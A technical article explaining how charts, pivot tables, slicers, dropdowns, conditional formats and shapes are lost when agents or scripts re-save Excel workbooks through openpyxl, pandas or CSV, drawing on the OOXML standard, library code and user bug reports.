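# How workbook features are lost when AI agents edit spreadsheets through pandas, openpyxl or CSV

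## What is inside a workbook file, and what happens when a program re-saves it

A workbook is the file in which a spreadsheet program such as Microsoft Excel stores one or more sheets of cells. Most workbooks used at work also hold charts, dropdown lists, colour rules, links to other files, and macros, which are small programs that run inside Excel. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by writing and running code, often edits a workbook without opening Excel. It writes a few lines of Python that load the workbook with a file library (a programming library that reads and writes workbook files), change some cells and save the result. The two most used libraries are openpyxl, which represents the workbook with its sheets and much of its formatting, and pandas, a data analysis library that reads sheets as plain tables. Some agents instead go through CSV, a text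 format that holds only values separated by commas. In each case, the saved file lacks whatever the software did not read.

Suppose a department keeps its budget in `budget.xlsm`. The main sheet has a row for each kind of spending and a column for each month, with a column chart beside the figures. A second sheet holds a pivot table, a summary that Excel computes from rows of data, and a slicer, a panel of buttons that filters the summary. Staff choose a cost centre from a dropdown whose options come from a list on another sheet. A conditional format turns a status cell red when its text contains "over budget". A button runs a macro that prepares the monthly report. Formulas refer to the travel total by a named range, `TravelTotal`, instead of a cell address, and one formula takes last year's figure from a different file. Somebody asks an agent to "change the March travel figure". The person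 doesn't mention that the chart, the dropdown and the macro must still be there afterwards, which someone making the same change by hand in Excel never has to think about.

### Parts and relationships

Excel has saved new workbooks as .xlsx files by default since the 2007 version. Microsoft developed the format, Ecma International standardised it as ECMA-376 in 2006, and ISO approved it as ISO/IEC 29500 in 2008. The standards documents are more than six thousand pages long, according to the Library of Congress' *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500:2008-2016, ECMA-376, Editions 1-5*. A workbook with macros has the extension .xlsm but the same basic structure.

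The file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, mostly XML (text that marks up data with nested tags). Anyone can see them by renaming a copy to end in .zip and opening it. In the standard, each of these files is called a part. In a worksheet part, a `<c>` element stands for a cell, `<f>` for its formula and `<v>` for its value. When a cell has a formula, `<v>` usually holds the cached value, the result that Excel last computed. The March travel figure in the budget is a single `<v>` in one worksheet part. Excel usually keeps text in a shared part and puts only a reference to it in the cell.

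The rest of the budget is stored in other parts. Some of it is in extension lists, which are places in the XML that the standard reserves for later additions. The folder names below are the usual ones.

| In the budget | Where Excel keeps it |
|---|---|
| Figures and formulas | A part in `xl/worksheets`; text in `xl/sharedStrings.xml` |
| Column chart | A part in `xl/charts`; its position on the sheet in `xl/drawings` |
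| Pivot table | A part in `xl/pivotTables`; the pivot cache, a stored copy of the source data, in `xl/pivotCache` |
| Slicer | Parts of its own, with references in the extension lists of the worksheet and the workbook |
| Dropdown fed from another sheet | The worksheet part, in its extension list |
| Text-based conditional format | The worksheet part; for some rules, its extension list |
| Macro and button | The code in a VBA project part; the button in drawing and control parts |
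| Named range | `xl/workbook.xml` |
| Link to another file | An external-link part, with a stored copy of the linked values |

Relationships connect these parts. Each relationship has an ID, a type and a target, and is stored in a small separate part in a folder named `_rels` (Ngo, 2008, *Office Open XML Overview*). To draw the budget's chart, Excel starts from the workbook part and follows a relationship to the worksheet. There it finds an element with an ID such as `rId1` and looks up that ID in the worksheet's relationships to reach the drawing part. The drawing has its own relationships, one of which leads to the chart. If any of these links is missing, Excel cannot reach the chart, even if the chart's XML is still in the archive. File names matter much less. Office 2007 opened the sample files in Microsoft's *OPC implementation test documents* despite their unusual part names, because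 the relationships were in order. The `[Content_Types].xml` part lists every part's content type, so a program can tell a chart from a worksheet before parsing either.

The designers meant this structure to suit small tools. A conforming program can do as little as update copyright notices in a batch, to use Ngo's example, and can change an element deep in the XML without disturbing the rest. The format therefore allows a program to change the March figure without losing the chart. The program could rewrite the one worksheet part and copy the others unchanged, although most file libraries work differently.

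### The extension list, and the duty to preserve it

The standard for workbook files sets aside an element, `extLst`, where later versions of Excel or other companies' software can store things that the original XML vocabulary lacks. Excel 2010 introduced slicers, for example, and the 2006 vocabulary had no element for them. If Microsoft had put new elements among the old ones, older programs might have rejected the file. Microsoft's *ExtensionList Class* reproduces the standard's list of the nearly seventy elements that can contain an `extLst`, from a single cell up to the whole workbook.

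Each entry in the list has an identifier, the `uri`, by which a program decides whether it has code for the contents. For a dropdown in the newer form, the skeleton looks like this:

```xml
<extLst>
  <ext uri="{CCE6A557-97BC-4B89-ADB6-D9C93CAAB3DF}">
    <!-- definition of the dropdown -->
  </ext>
</extLst>
```

Microsoft's *WorksheetExtension Class* includes data validations (the rules behind dropdowns), protected ranges and slicer lists among the additions for Office 2010. Microsoft's *WorkbookExtension Class* includes slicer caches and additional pivot caches for the whole workbook. So a worksheet can store some dropdowns in its main XML and others in its extension list, and they look the same to the user.

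Microsoft's *Extension Class* reproduces a clause from ISO/IEC 29500 that requires a program to preserve extensions it has no code to process and write them out whole. The one exception is an extension whose host has been removed, so if a user deletes a sheet, the sheet's extensions go with it. Microsoft's *Office Shared Extensibility in Office Open XML Structure*, a specification from August 2024, sets the same requirement for newer extension lists. docx4java's *futureMetadata (Future Metadata)* reproduces the reason from the entry for a related storage area in the first edition of the standard. A version 1 program may ignore data from version 2 but still round-trip it, so that people with either version can work on the same spreadsheet. A round trip here means loading a workbook and saving it again, with or without an edit in between.

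A program may need to edit an entry to preserve it. If someone inserts a row above the dropdown, the cell addresses inside its extension go out of date. Microsoft's *SpreadsheetML Extensibility Elements* therefore lets a program adjust cell references in certain standard elements even when it does not recognise the extension around them.

Programs have much weaker obligations to preserve content outside extension lists. Producers are only "encouraged" to keep relationships whose types the standard does not define, along with the parts those relationships lead to. Durusau, in *Preservation question*, quoted that clause to the committee behind the OpenDocument format and remarked that "encouraged" is not equivalent to "shall". If no relationship leads to a part, a program may discard it on saving, under a clause that Haug (2015) cited in *Seemingly-orphan parts*. Haug was answering Murata Makoto,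 who had told the standards committee that existing implementations do discard such parts. A lighter way to add markup is to label it "ignorable", but ISO/IEC (2016) caution in TR 30114-1, their guidelines on extensions, that such markup will almost certainly be lost.

The standard fully defines other features, such as the column chart, but a given program may have no code for them. ISO/IEC (2016), in the main text of the standard, does not require a program to process everything in a file. It advises that a program which removes elements, and so changes what the document means, should declare this in its documentation. Its example is a batch processor that reads formulas and saves only the computed values. On a plain reading, a library breaks an explicit rule if it keeps the budget's worksheet but deletes the unrecognised dropdown extension, whereas it stays within the guidelines if it deletes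 the chart and its documentation says so. The department loses a feature in both cases, and few of its staff will have read the documentation.

### Load, model, rewrite

The loss happens because of how a typical file library edits. It does not change the archive in place. It turns the archive into an object model, the set of workbook features that the library can represent in memory, and later produces a new archive from that model. The source code of openpyxl 3.1 shows the sequence, here applied to the budget:

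1. The loading code in openpyxl opens the ZIP archive and reads the content-type list, the shared text, the workbook part, the document properties, the theme and the styles.
2. For each worksheet it parses the cells and then searches the sheet's relationships for particular types, among them comments, drawings and pivot tables. It does not look for slicers, so it never opens the slicer part. From a drawing it collects charts and images. A text box in the same drawing is neither, and gets no object in memory.
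3. It attaches the named ranges and closes the archive. From this point the program works only with the object model.
4. The agent's code assigns a new value to the March travel cell.
5. On saving, the writer in openpyxl starts with a fresh content-type list and empty lists of charts, images, drawings, comments and pivot tables. It fills them from the object model and writes new XML into a new archive. If the agent saves under the old name, this archive replaces the original.

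Step 4 does not affect which features are lost. An agent that loads the budget, changes nothing and saves it loses the same features as one that changes a hundred cells, because the loss depends on which of the file's features the object model does not represent. Choosing carefully which cells to edit therefore does not protect the rest of the workbook.

openpyxl also loses information from parts of the file that it does read. In a copy of the library hosted by GeneNetwork, the code that writes `workbook.xml` creates a new set of workbook properties and fills in at most two of them, the workbook's code name and its date system. The line has a comment beside it that reads "needs a mapping to the workbook for preservation". Other properties in the same place, including one for how Excel should update links when it opens the file, fall back to their defaults. The sheets also get new relationship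 IDs, counted from `rId1`. This does no harm because the writer renumbers the references to match, but it means that two archives can differ in many bytes without any difference that a user would notice.

Although openpyxl closes the archive in step 3, it keeps a copy in memory if the `keep_vba` option is on (it is off by default), so that it can carry macro code into the new file. It does not use that copy to restore everything else.

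A text editor, by contrast, keeps content that it cannot interpret. When someone changes one number in a program's settings file in Notepad, Notepad holds the whole text in memory and writes it all back, so the other settings survive. A file library can interpret a workbook well enough to find the cell for March travel and give it a number format, which Notepad cannot do with a ZIP archive. But the library keeps less of the file, because everything has to pass through its object model.

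Excel also loads a workbook into memory and writes out a new file, so rewriting alone does not cause the loss. Excel's object model covers its own features, and according to Microsoft's 2024 specification, Office preserves unknown parts if they are related to known ones. A file library could do the same with enough work. Each feature that its developers add to its object model can be kept when a file is loaded and re-saved, which is why whether openpyxl loses charts has changed over the years and depends on the version.

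### Dropped, altered and flattened, usually in silence

A program that re-saves a workbook can damage a feature in three ways. It can drop the feature, as when the slicer beside a pivot table disappears. It can alter the feature's properties, so that a column chart survives but with different colours or without its labels. It can also flatten the feature, replacing a live object with plain cell values. A flattened pivot table still shows its totals in the right cells, but nobody can refresh or filter it, and a flattened formula is a number that no longer changes with its inputs. Flattening is easy to miss because the numbers are correct when the file is saved.

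Most of these losses are silent. The agent's code finishes without an error, and the requester opens the budget and sees the new March travel figure. Excel gives no warning either, because a library that writes the whole file afresh from its model leaves out both the chart and every reference to it, so the workbook is still valid. If the worksheet still contained the ID of a drawing that was missing from the archive, Excel would probably report a damaged file and offer to repair it. Some mistakes do produce a visible error. openpyxl's *Tutorial* shows that if a script loads a macro workbook with the default settings and saves it again as .xlsm, Excel will not open it, and an agent or its user is likely to notice that soon.

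According to the same tutorial, openpyxl does not read every item in an Excel file, so "shapes will be lost from existing files" when a script opens and saves them under the same name. A copy saved under a new name would lack the shapes too, but the original would still be available for comparison. Saving under the old name overwrites the original without warning, as the tutorial also notes. openpyxl does print a message when it removes certain extensions, but the message appears in the output of the agent's script, which the person who asked for the change may never read. That person may not discover the loss until weeks later, when someone in the department clicks on the cost-centre cell and no list opens.

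## Charts, images and pivot tables: dropped until 2018, partly kept since

If someone had re-saved the department's budget with openpyxl in 2016, the column chart would have disappeared. The library could create new charts by then, but it had no code for reading existing ones. The *Charts* documentation for openpyxl 2.4 began with a warning that included the sentence "Charts in existing workbooks will be lost."

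Users still ran into these losses. Agent Smith, in *Existing charts in excel document get whiped out*, posted a script that loaded `in.xlsx` and immediately saved it as `out.xlsx`. The new file kept everything except the charts. Vartanian, in *Pivot table changed to plain text after saving file*, wanted a script to replace the data on one sheet so that a pivot table on another would update when somebody opened the file. Loading and saving the file without editing it turned the pivot table into plain text.

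The chart vanished and the pivot table was only flattened because Excel stores them differently. A chart floats above the cells and leaves nothing in them, while Excel writes a pivot table's labels and totals into the worksheet part as ordinary values. openpyxl 2.4 read that part but ignored the pivot cache and the pivot table definition, which contains the instructions for computing the totals.

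### What version 2.5 began to read

The release notes of openpyxl (2024) give the dates.

| Version | Date | What openpyxl could now read and write back |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.0, first alpha | 30 May 2017 | Pivot tables |
| 2.5.0, second alpha | 25 June 2017 | Charts |
| 2.5.0 | 24 January 2018 | Both, in a regular release |
| 2.5.5 | 4 August 2018 | Images |
| 2.6, first alpha | 21 November 2018 | Chart sheets, on which a chart fills the whole sheet |
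| 2.6.2 | 29 March 2019 | The link from a pivot chart to its pivot table |
| 3.0.4 | 24 June 2020 | Bubble charts |
| 3.1.0 | 31 January 2023 | The border and fill of a chart as a whole |

Python's installer skips alpha versions unless a user asks for them, so most people got the change in January 2018. Support for keeping images came six months later. Until then, a sheet with a chart and a company logo still lost the logo, although the chart was kept.

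Reading more of the file also gave openpyxl more ways to fail, because a chart it had once ignored could now stop it from opening a workbook. The release notes after version 2.5 list a series of fixes for pie charts, 3D charts and pivot tables whose data did not come from a worksheet. In *Unable to load workbook with charts*, Schoenfeld could not open a workbook because a chart had an axis type that the code did not handle. Such a crash is a nuisance but does not damage the file, because the script stops before it saves anything.

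Heitzig reported in *Excel file with bubble chart* that openpyxl 2.6.4 and 3.0.3 loaded a template with a bubble chart and saved it without an error. Excel then found unreadable content in the new file and repaired it by removing the bubble chart, leaving the rest intact.

In the documentation for openpyxl 2.5, *Simple usage* still warned that images and charts "will be lost from existing files" when a script saves under the same name. The warning was out of date for charts but remained true for images until 2.5.5. The current openpyxl tutorial warns only about shapes, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that everything else survives.

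### Rebuilding a chart instead of copying it

Each chart, picture or shape on a worksheet sits inside an anchor, an entry in the drawing part that ties its position to particular cells. For each anchor that contains a chart, openpyxl 3.1 reads the chart part and builds a Python chart object. This object keeps the original anchor, so the chart returns to the same place when the workbook is saved. For each anchor that contains a picture, openpyxl opens the image file with Pillow, a separate imaging library.

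The reader loads pivot tables last. It follows the sheet's relationship to each pivot table definition and parses the definition, which contains the number of its cache. The reader uses that number to attach the matching cache from the workbook.

On saving, openpyxl generates fresh XML for each chart, each pivot table and each cache.

A program that copied the chart would move the bytes of `chart1.xml` and its relationships into the new archive, preserving every detail, including those the program has no code for. Rebuilding the chart lets a script change its title or add a data series, but the rebuilt chart keeps only the properties that both the reading code and the writing code support.

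When openpyxl reads a chart, it keeps only the data series and their axes, the title, the legend, the layout, the rules for blank and hidden cells, the floor and walls of a 3D chart, the link to a pivot table, and the border and fill of the whole chart. Its writing code can also save a chart style number and rounded corners, but the reading code never fills these in, so they are empty on saving and Excel uses its defaults. openpyxl neither reads nor writes a font chosen for the whole chart.

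The library creates a new plot area (the rectangle behind the columns) for every chart. It copies the layout and data series from the old plot area, but not the old plot area's background. A chart with a pale yellow background should therefore keep the yellow, while a grey plot area inside it should revert to the default.

### What users saw change

Helfer's *Too much information lost when saving workbook* gives the fullest list of faults in charts that survived. After a script updated a complex report, some charts looked the same, but others had slightly or totally different colours. Axis labels were missing, charts had borders that were switched off in the original, and lines, labels and boxes drawn inside the charts were gone.

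Later versions fixed part of this. The release notes for 2.6.2 list a fix for changing chart colours. The chart reader in openpyxl 3.0 lacks the line that now carries over the border and fill, so until 3.1 came out in January 2023, a chart whose author had removed the border would lose that setting on every save. In 3.1 a script can also set these properties, and openpyxl's *Advanced Options with Graphical Properties* includes the code for removing a border or making the background transparent.

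openpyxl still loses shapes inside a chart. Excel stores them in a separate drawing part, which the chart refers to through a relationship. openpyxl writes each chart as a single XML file with no relationships, so Excel can't find the shapes. openpyxl also loses the style and colour parts that recent versions of Excel store beside each chart. This loss is less visible because Excel writes most of the resulting colours into the chart's own XML as well.

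Helfer's proposed remedy was to "only exchange the parts that have changed and copy all the remaining files". This would have preserved the charts in the report and is close to what the file format's designers intended.

*Title of existing charts get broken*, by Pinnow, describes a script that wrote the number 1 into a cell on the first sheet, and the chart on the second sheet lost its title. Pinnow used Excel 2016 but didn't give the version of openpyxl. The title is on both lists in the current code, so if the fault still exists, it must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the library parses the title's contents.

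A chart also loses the name its author chose and any alternative text for screen readers. Both are stored in the chart's frame, which openpyxl discards when it reads the file. Its drawing code then puts each chart into a new frame named "Chart 1", "Chart 2" and so on. The change isn't visible on the sheet, but if the macro behind the budget's button copies a chart called "TravelChart" into the monthly report, it will no longer find that chart. Pictures are less affected because the library reuses their original frames.

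In *openyxl reading existing file*, CM (2021) reports that a simple column chart of four cells was missing after openpyxl loaded and saved the workbook. Charlie Clark, who maintains openpyxl, called this unusual if there was no error message and asked for the file. CM attached it, and the thread ends there. Openpyxl's code clearly reads column charts, and a single undiagnosed case doesn't outweigh that, but it is a reason to check the saved file even when the chart is ordinary.

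According to the openpyxl tutorial, the library's function for copying a worksheet leaves out images and charts. If an agent uses it to create a new month's sheet from last month's, the new sheet will lack any images and charts that remain on the original.

### Pivot tables and pivot charts

Pivot tables survive a round trip better than their early history suggests. In *Pivot Chart from xlsx file is being modified to Normal Chart*, Boshoff used openpyxl 2.6.1 as a small reporting engine, which is what Vartanian had wanted to do. A template held pivot tables based on an empty data sheet, and a script filled in the data. The pivot tables kept their refresh-on-open setting and refreshed when a user opened the file.

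openpyxl does not compute the pivot table. It writes the definition and the cache back as it found them, so the summary shows the old totals until Excel refreshes it. If two pivot tables shared one cache, they still share it afterwards. The writer reaches caches only through the pivot tables on the sheets, and in the copy of the library at GeneNetwork the workbook part's list of caches depends on the same pivot tables. A cache that no pivot table uses would therefore disappear.

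openpyxl also rebuilds the XML for the pivot table's definition and cache, which has many elements and attributes that took years to cover. According to the release notes, version 3.0.6 (January 2021) fixed errors on opening some pivot tables, 3.0.10 (May 2022) fixed a problem with pivot table formats, and 3.1.3 (May 2024) fixed the writing of a rarer kind of cache. An agent using an older version may still run into any of these bugs.

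Boshoff complained about the pivot charts, which had become ordinary charts in the saved file. A pivot chart takes its data from a pivot table and changes shape with it, but these charts referred to fixed cells that covered only part of the refreshed pivot table. The dashboard looked fine at first glance but left out data.

A pivot chart differs from an ordinary one by a reference in its XML, `pivotSource`, which names the pivot table. The chart reader in openpyxl 2.5 has no code to read this reference, so it was lost between loading and saving. The release notes list the fix in 2.6.2, less than two weeks after the date in the filename of Boshoff's sample, and the current reader includes the missing code.

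A later case has no such explanation. In *Pivot chart get modified after saving XLSM file*, Ignacio C used version 3.0.3, which already kept the reference. After a save, the pivot chart in a macro workbook had lost its buttons above and below the vertical axis, the first value on the horizontal axis and the first value of its reference area. When Ignacio C converted the same file to .xlsx and repeated the test, the chart was undamaged. The two scripts differed only in the option for keeping macros. With that option on, openpyxl copies some old parts into the new file, but not charts, so the code does not obviously explain the difference. The problem would matter for the budget, an .xlsm file, if somebody added a pivot chart.

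### Shapes, embedded files and newer charts

The documentation is accurate about shapes. In *The shapes in the loaded workbook are all removed after save*, Kubo inserted shapes from Excel's menu and lost all of them after loading and saving the workbook with version 3.0.3. The user who filed *Shapes and Text in shape getting lost when saving* lost a lot of text along with the shapes that contained it.

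openpyxl has classes for shapes, connecting lines and groups, and it can parse them. The writing code in openpyxl generates anchors only for charts and images, though, so an ordinary text box has no way back into the file. Grouping makes this worse. The code searches for charts directly under an anchor, and if someone has grouped a chart with a text box in Excel, the chart is one level further down. By the code, it would go too.

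A shape can even cause openpyxl to drop the other objects on its sheet. Peter (2019), in *DrawingML objects*, expected to lose the drawings in a file and only wanted to keep the images. A file from LibreOffice lost only its drawings, but a file from Excel lost its images too. Peter traced this to one arrow, whose XML gave the edges of a rectangle as letters where openpyxl expected whole numbers. As far as Peter could tell from the standard, the letters were valid. Clark agreed that it looked like a bug, probably an easy one to fix, and explained that support for drawings was incomplete largely because that part of the standard is so extensive and abstract.

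That arrow may no longer cause trouble, but openpyxl can still lose charts in the same way. If any part of a drawing fails to parse, the function that collects charts and images returns two empty lists for the whole sheet. It also prints a warning that support is limited to charts and images and that "Shapes and drawings will be lost." An agent that reads this warning would reasonably assume that the sheet's charts are safe, but they are lost too.

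The same function drops images that are in WMF, an old Windows format for line art, or that Pillow cannot open, and it prints a warning in both cases. If Pillow is not installed, it drops every image and prints nothing. Pillow is installed separately, so the same script can keep the company logo on one machine and delete it on another. In *Images are not being read from excel file*, a user counted five images on a sheet, but openpyxl found only three. The report does not identify the cause, but grouping may also be the cause here, because the code takes at most one picture from a group.

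Excel can also embed whole files in a sheet, such as a PDF behind an icon. Carpenter (2024), in *Embedded Objects lost on workbook save*, found that openpyxl removed these files and asked whether there were plans to support them. Clark had none and said that "the library only handles what it knows how to handle". Clark explained that extracting an embedded file from the archive is straightforward, but a library also needs somewhere to keep the data and an interface through which scripts can use it, so support would probably stay limited to images for the foreseeable future.

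Carpenter tried to add the support anyway and ran into a problem that also affects newer charts. Excel wraps some objects in an element called `AlternateContent`, which holds a modern version and a fallback for older programs. Carpenter's parser had no definition for the wrapper, so it found none of the objects inside. openpyxl skips any XML element that its classes do not define, without raising an error.

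Excel 2016 introduced waterfall, treemap and sunburst charts, and funnel charts followed. Excel stores them in a new kind of chart part with its own XML elements, and puts the reference to that part inside an `AlternateContent` wrapper in the drawing. openpyxl's current *Charts* documentation lists ten families of chart, from area to surface, and none of the newer ones. Judging from the code and the file format, openpyxl finds a seemingly empty anchor when it reads such a drawing, so it builds no chart and prints no warning. No reported case confirms this. If it is right, a waterfall chart is lost in 2026 just as a column chart was in 2016, except that the documentation no longer mentions the risk.

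### The budget's chart and pivot table today

Work on openpyxl 3.2, with "significant improvements" to macros, controls and drawings, had already begun when Clark (2023) announced version 3.1 in *ANN*. The developers later withdrew a beta of 3.2 with the comment "Not ready". In September 2025 Clark told Stidham (2025), in *Updating for Python 3.12-3.14*, that the library had not been the main focus for a good while and that 3.2 still needed work. In November 2026 the newest regular release was still 3.1.5, which Debian had packaged in August 2024, so an agent that installs openpyxl today gets the behaviour of 3.1. Debian's *openpyxl* also lists a patch from May 2026 for an error that occurs when a script saves a workbook with images more than once.

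With that version, the budget's column chart should survive in the same place, with the same data, title, legend and outer border, and be named "Chart 1". It would lose any coloured plot area and any note drawn inside it, and a text box beside it would also disappear. If the sheet also held a shape that openpyxl could not parse, the whole chart would be lost. The pivot table should keep working and retain its cache, but the slicer next to it would disappear. These predictions are based on the library's code and users' reports, and have not been tested on an actual file.

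## Dropdowns and conditional formats stored as Excel extensions

openpyxl drops the budget's slicer because Excel stores slicers as extensions, and openpyxl does not write extensions back. The cost-centre dropdown disappears for the same reason, although it looks like a much more ordinary feature. Its cell keeps whatever cost centre somebody chose last, so the sheet looks the same after the save. But the next person can now type "Reserch" into it, and a formula that adds up the spending for Research will leave out that row.

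Some dropdowns survive, depending on where their options come from. In *Type of data validation being removed when saving excel file*, Leah described a workbook whose dropdowns took their options from a sheet called `lookups`. After a script re-saved the file, the dropdowns and the notes attached to them were gone. When Leah instead typed the options into the rule, separated by commas, the dropdown survived. Leah also printed the sheet's validation rules with openpyxl. The output showed the typed list but was empty for the list from another sheet, so a script can't use openpyxl's list of rules to find out which dropdowns it will lose.

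### Two ways to store the same dropdown

If the department had typed its cost centres into the rule, the worksheet part would contain something like this:

```xml
<dataValidations count="1">
  <dataValidation type="list" allowBlank="1" showErrorMessage="1" sqref="B2:B40">
    <formula1>"Research,Sales,Support"</formula1>
  </dataValidation>
</dataValidations>
```

In the original form, the `sqref` attribute gives the cells that have the dropdown, and `formula1` gives the options. Docx4java's copy of the standard has an example of this form for a cell that accepts only whole numbers. In GeneNetwork's copy of openpyxl, the class for validation rules has fields for the cells, the options, the error message and the input prompt, so the library can read such a rule and write it back.

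The budget's dropdown takes its options from another sheet, here called `Lists`. Excel 2010 and later versions put a rule like that at the end of the worksheet part, in the extension list. With the namespace declarations left out, it looks like this:

```xml
<extLst>
  <ext uri="{CCE6A557-97BC-4B89-ADB6-D9C93CAAB3DF}">
    <x14:dataValidations count="1">
      <x14:dataValidation type="list" allowBlank="1" showErrorMessage="1">
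        <x14:formula1><xm:f>Lists!$A$2:$A$4</xm:f></x14:formula1>
        <xm:sqref>B2:B40</xm:sqref>
      </x14:dataValidation>
    </x14:dataValidations>
  </ext>
</extLst>
```

The prefix `x14` marks elements that Microsoft added for Office 2010 (version 14). A validation rule in this form contains almost the same information as one in the original form. The main difference, described in Microsoft's *2.6.5 CT_DataValidation*, is that the cell range is stored in its own element instead of an attribute. openpyxl's class for validation rules covers only the original form.

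Excel needed a second form because Excel 2007 did not let users point a dropdown directly at another sheet. Excel 2010 did, and Microsoft stored the new kind of rule in an extension so that Excel 2007 could still open the file. Excel 2007 users got around the restriction by naming the list and using the name as the source. A dropdown built that way should still be in the original form and survive a save, even though its options are on another sheet.

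The original form can hold a reference to another sheet. Matt (2016), in *Excel was unable to open the file... and it removed Data validation*, used openpyxl to write such a reference into `formula1`. Excel accepted it, but Matt then had to switch on validation by hand in every cell. A script could rebuild the budget's dropdown the same way if its author knew the dropdown had existed. The script would also have to switch on the error message, which is off by default for new rules in openpyxl 3.1. Without it, the cell offers the list but still accepts misspellings such as "Reserch".

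### Conditional formats that look alike

The loss of conditional formats is harder to predict. A long-time openpyxl user reported in *BUG* that version 3.0.10 kept a rule for values "equal to" something but removed a rule for text "starting with" something. Users choose both rules from the same dialog in Excel.

The "starting with" rule was already in the original standard, before Excel 2010. docx4java's copy of the standard lists `beginsWith` as a rule type, along with `cellIs`, which is used for comparisons such as "equal to".

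For the LibreOffice bug report *Conditional Formatting CELLIS and BEGINSWITH not working correctly (Xlsx)*, Donkers (2018) made the same conditional formatting rule, for cells that begin with a hyphen, in two new workbooks. One was made in Calc, LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, and the other in Excel 2016. Excel saved the rule as an extension. Calc saved it in the original form, and Excel opened that file without trouble.

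The XML that Donkers posted suggests a reason. In the original form, the text to search for is a fixed attribute, `text="-"`. The extension uses a formula instead, so the text could come from a cell, perhaps on another sheet. Excel may use the extension only when somebody enters the text as a formula. If so, many rules with plain text would survive. The budget's rule for "over budget" could be in either form, and the only sure way to find out is to look at the XML.

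If openpyxl drops the rule, the status cell still contains "over budget" but returns to its ordinary colour. Someone who only scans the column for red would conclude that every item is within budget.

When Donkers opened the Excel file in Calc 6.1.2, Calc also failed to import the whole extension, keeping the range of cells but losing the condition and the format.

A conditional format can also survive in a simpler form. The original standard defines data bars, which draw a bar in each cell according to its value, and Microsoft's *Excel (.xlsx) Extensions to the Office Open XML SpreadsheetML File Format* defines them again for newer versions of Excel. If a file contains both definitions, openpyxl should keep the older one, and the bar should lose some of its settings. This is consistent with openpyxl's code, where the class for conditional formats accepts an extension list when it reads one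 from a file but doesn't store it.

### The warning, and where it appears

openpyxl 3.1.5 contains a table of nine extension identifiers. The library uses it only to put a name into a warning. The names cover these features:

- conditional formatting and data validation
- sparklines, which are tiny charts inside single cells
- slicers, which have two identifiers
- timelines, which filter a pivot table by date
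- protected ranges, which particular people can edit on an otherwise locked sheet
- ignored errors, meaning cells where a user has told Excel to stop showing its green error triangle
- web extensions, which are add-ins built with web technology

Six of the nine entries match Microsoft's list of worksheet extensions for Office 2010.

When openpyxl 2.4 reaches an extension list in a worksheet, it looks up each entry's identifier in the table and issues a warning with the name it finds, or with the word "Unknown" if it finds none. It stores nothing from the list. When the script saves the workbook, openpyxl writes the sheet's elements in order, from the sheet properties to the tables, and has no step for writing an extension list.

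The lookup has a small bug. The code converts the identifier from the file to upper case, but two identifiers in the table, for timelines and one of the slicer entries, contain lower-case letters and so can never match. If version 3.1 still does this, a workbook with a timeline produces a warning about an "Unknown" extension, and searching a log for "Timeline" won't find the warning.

For the conditional formats in *BUG*, the message was "Conditional Formatting extension is not supported and will be removed", preceded by the path and line number of the openpyxl code that issued it. Python sends warnings to the error output, which a programmer sees in the terminal or below a notebook cell. An agent receives them only if the tool that runs the script passes the error output on. If the script runs on a server every night, the message is at best saved in a log file.

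The warning doesn't include the sheet, the cells or the number of rules. By default, Python prints identical warnings from the same line of code only once, so a workbook about to lose dropdowns from ten sheets may produce only one warning. Some programmers who find the warning annoying switch off all warnings with one line of code.

The warning's timing is also confusing, because it appears when the script loads the workbook, before any damage to the file. A script that only reads last month's figures triggers the same message, though its file is in no danger. When a script saves over the original and makes the loss permanent, openpyxl gives no further warning. The file on disk stays the same until the script saves, but the user who filed *BUG* took the message to mean that openpyxl changes a file just by reading it.

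Other users made the opposite mistake of treating the warning as harmless. In *"Slicer list extension" warning message*, St. Louis (2017) got the warning for a workbook with slicers, commented, "It's a warning, so everything still works fine," and asked how to get rid of the message. Fifteen months later, another user replied in the thread that saving the workbook destroyed the slicers, even though the script had not touched their sheet.

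A script can lose workbook features without printing a warning. Comments in openpyxl's writing code mark the worksheet elements it does not write, including protected ranges, ignored errors, custom views and sheet backgrounds. These all belong to the original standard, so a file can contain them without any extension. The reading code in version 2.4 did not check for them, so it gave no warning. Excel can also store protected ranges and ignored errors as extensions. They are lost either way, but a warning appears only for the extension.

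Excel itself sometimes removes a dropdown. In Matt's case, Excel 2013 repaired a file saved by openpyxl and reported removing the data validation from the first sheet. LibreOffice had opened the same file without reporting a problem. Matt had been adding new dropdowns to an old, cluttered template, and nobody in the thread found the exact cause. The department would at least notice this kind of loss, because Excel reports it when somebody opens the file there.

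### The request to pass extensions through

Several users asked for openpyxl to preserve extensions on sheets that a script doesn't change. In *List-Data-Validation lost from source file*, Maurer described a script that only loaded a workbook and saved it again, yet a dropdown disappeared. In Maurer's real project, the dropdown was on a sheet that the script never changed, so Maurer asked why openpyxl rewrites such sheets at all. *Possibility for pass-through on non-standard data validation?* reports the same problem in a project that could not avoid the extension because other people prepared its templates in Excel. It proposes that openpyxl leave an extension unparsed and copy it into the new file if the script has not touched its sheet.

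These users wanted to prepare a template in Excel, fill in some cells with a script and get the rest back unchanged. That is a simpler request than creating dropdowns or slicers from Python, because a library can copy a piece of XML without interpreting it.

Clark, openpyxl's maintainer, answered several such questions over the years. In St. Louis's thread, Clark wrote in 2018 that slicers are lost because they are not part of OOXML, the standard for Office files. Clark thought support should be possible at some point but did not consider it a priority, and added in October 2020 that nothing would change unless somebody did the work or paid for it.

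That same month Steve B. (2020), in *UserWarning*, asked why openpyxl removes a useful feature that seems to work well. Clark again answered that the feature was not part of OOXML and called the warning "just a courtesy to users". Clark added that openpyxl supports the conditional formats in the specification and loses only some extended ones, and suggested traffic-light icons as a popular example. The original standard also includes icon sets, so openpyxl can be losing only some of them. A reply proposed a separate add-on for such features, which people would use at their own risk, and a bounty to pay for its upkeep.

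Clark's short answers leave out much of the case for this position. Microsoft has published the specification of its extensions since July 2009, but by April 2025 it had reached version 28 and defined more than 260 complex XML types. It now covers checkboxes in cells and Python code in Excel. Supporting all of this would be a large, ongoing job for a project that relies on contributors and the occasional contract.

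Copying an extension without parsing it is also risky. If a script inserts rows or deletes the `Lists` sheet, the copied rule's references become outdated. A developer could reasonably prefer losing the dropdown and getting a warning to having it applied to the wrong cells without notice.

### If nobody edited the sheet

Most of these risks disappear when the script doesn't edit the sheet, which is the case Maurer and others asked about. The "not part of OOXML" answer is also weaker in this case. The extension list itself is part of the standard, as the text Microsoft reproduces shows, and only its contents come from Microsoft. The origin of those contents explains why openpyxl has no Python object for a slicer, but a library can copy the XML without one.

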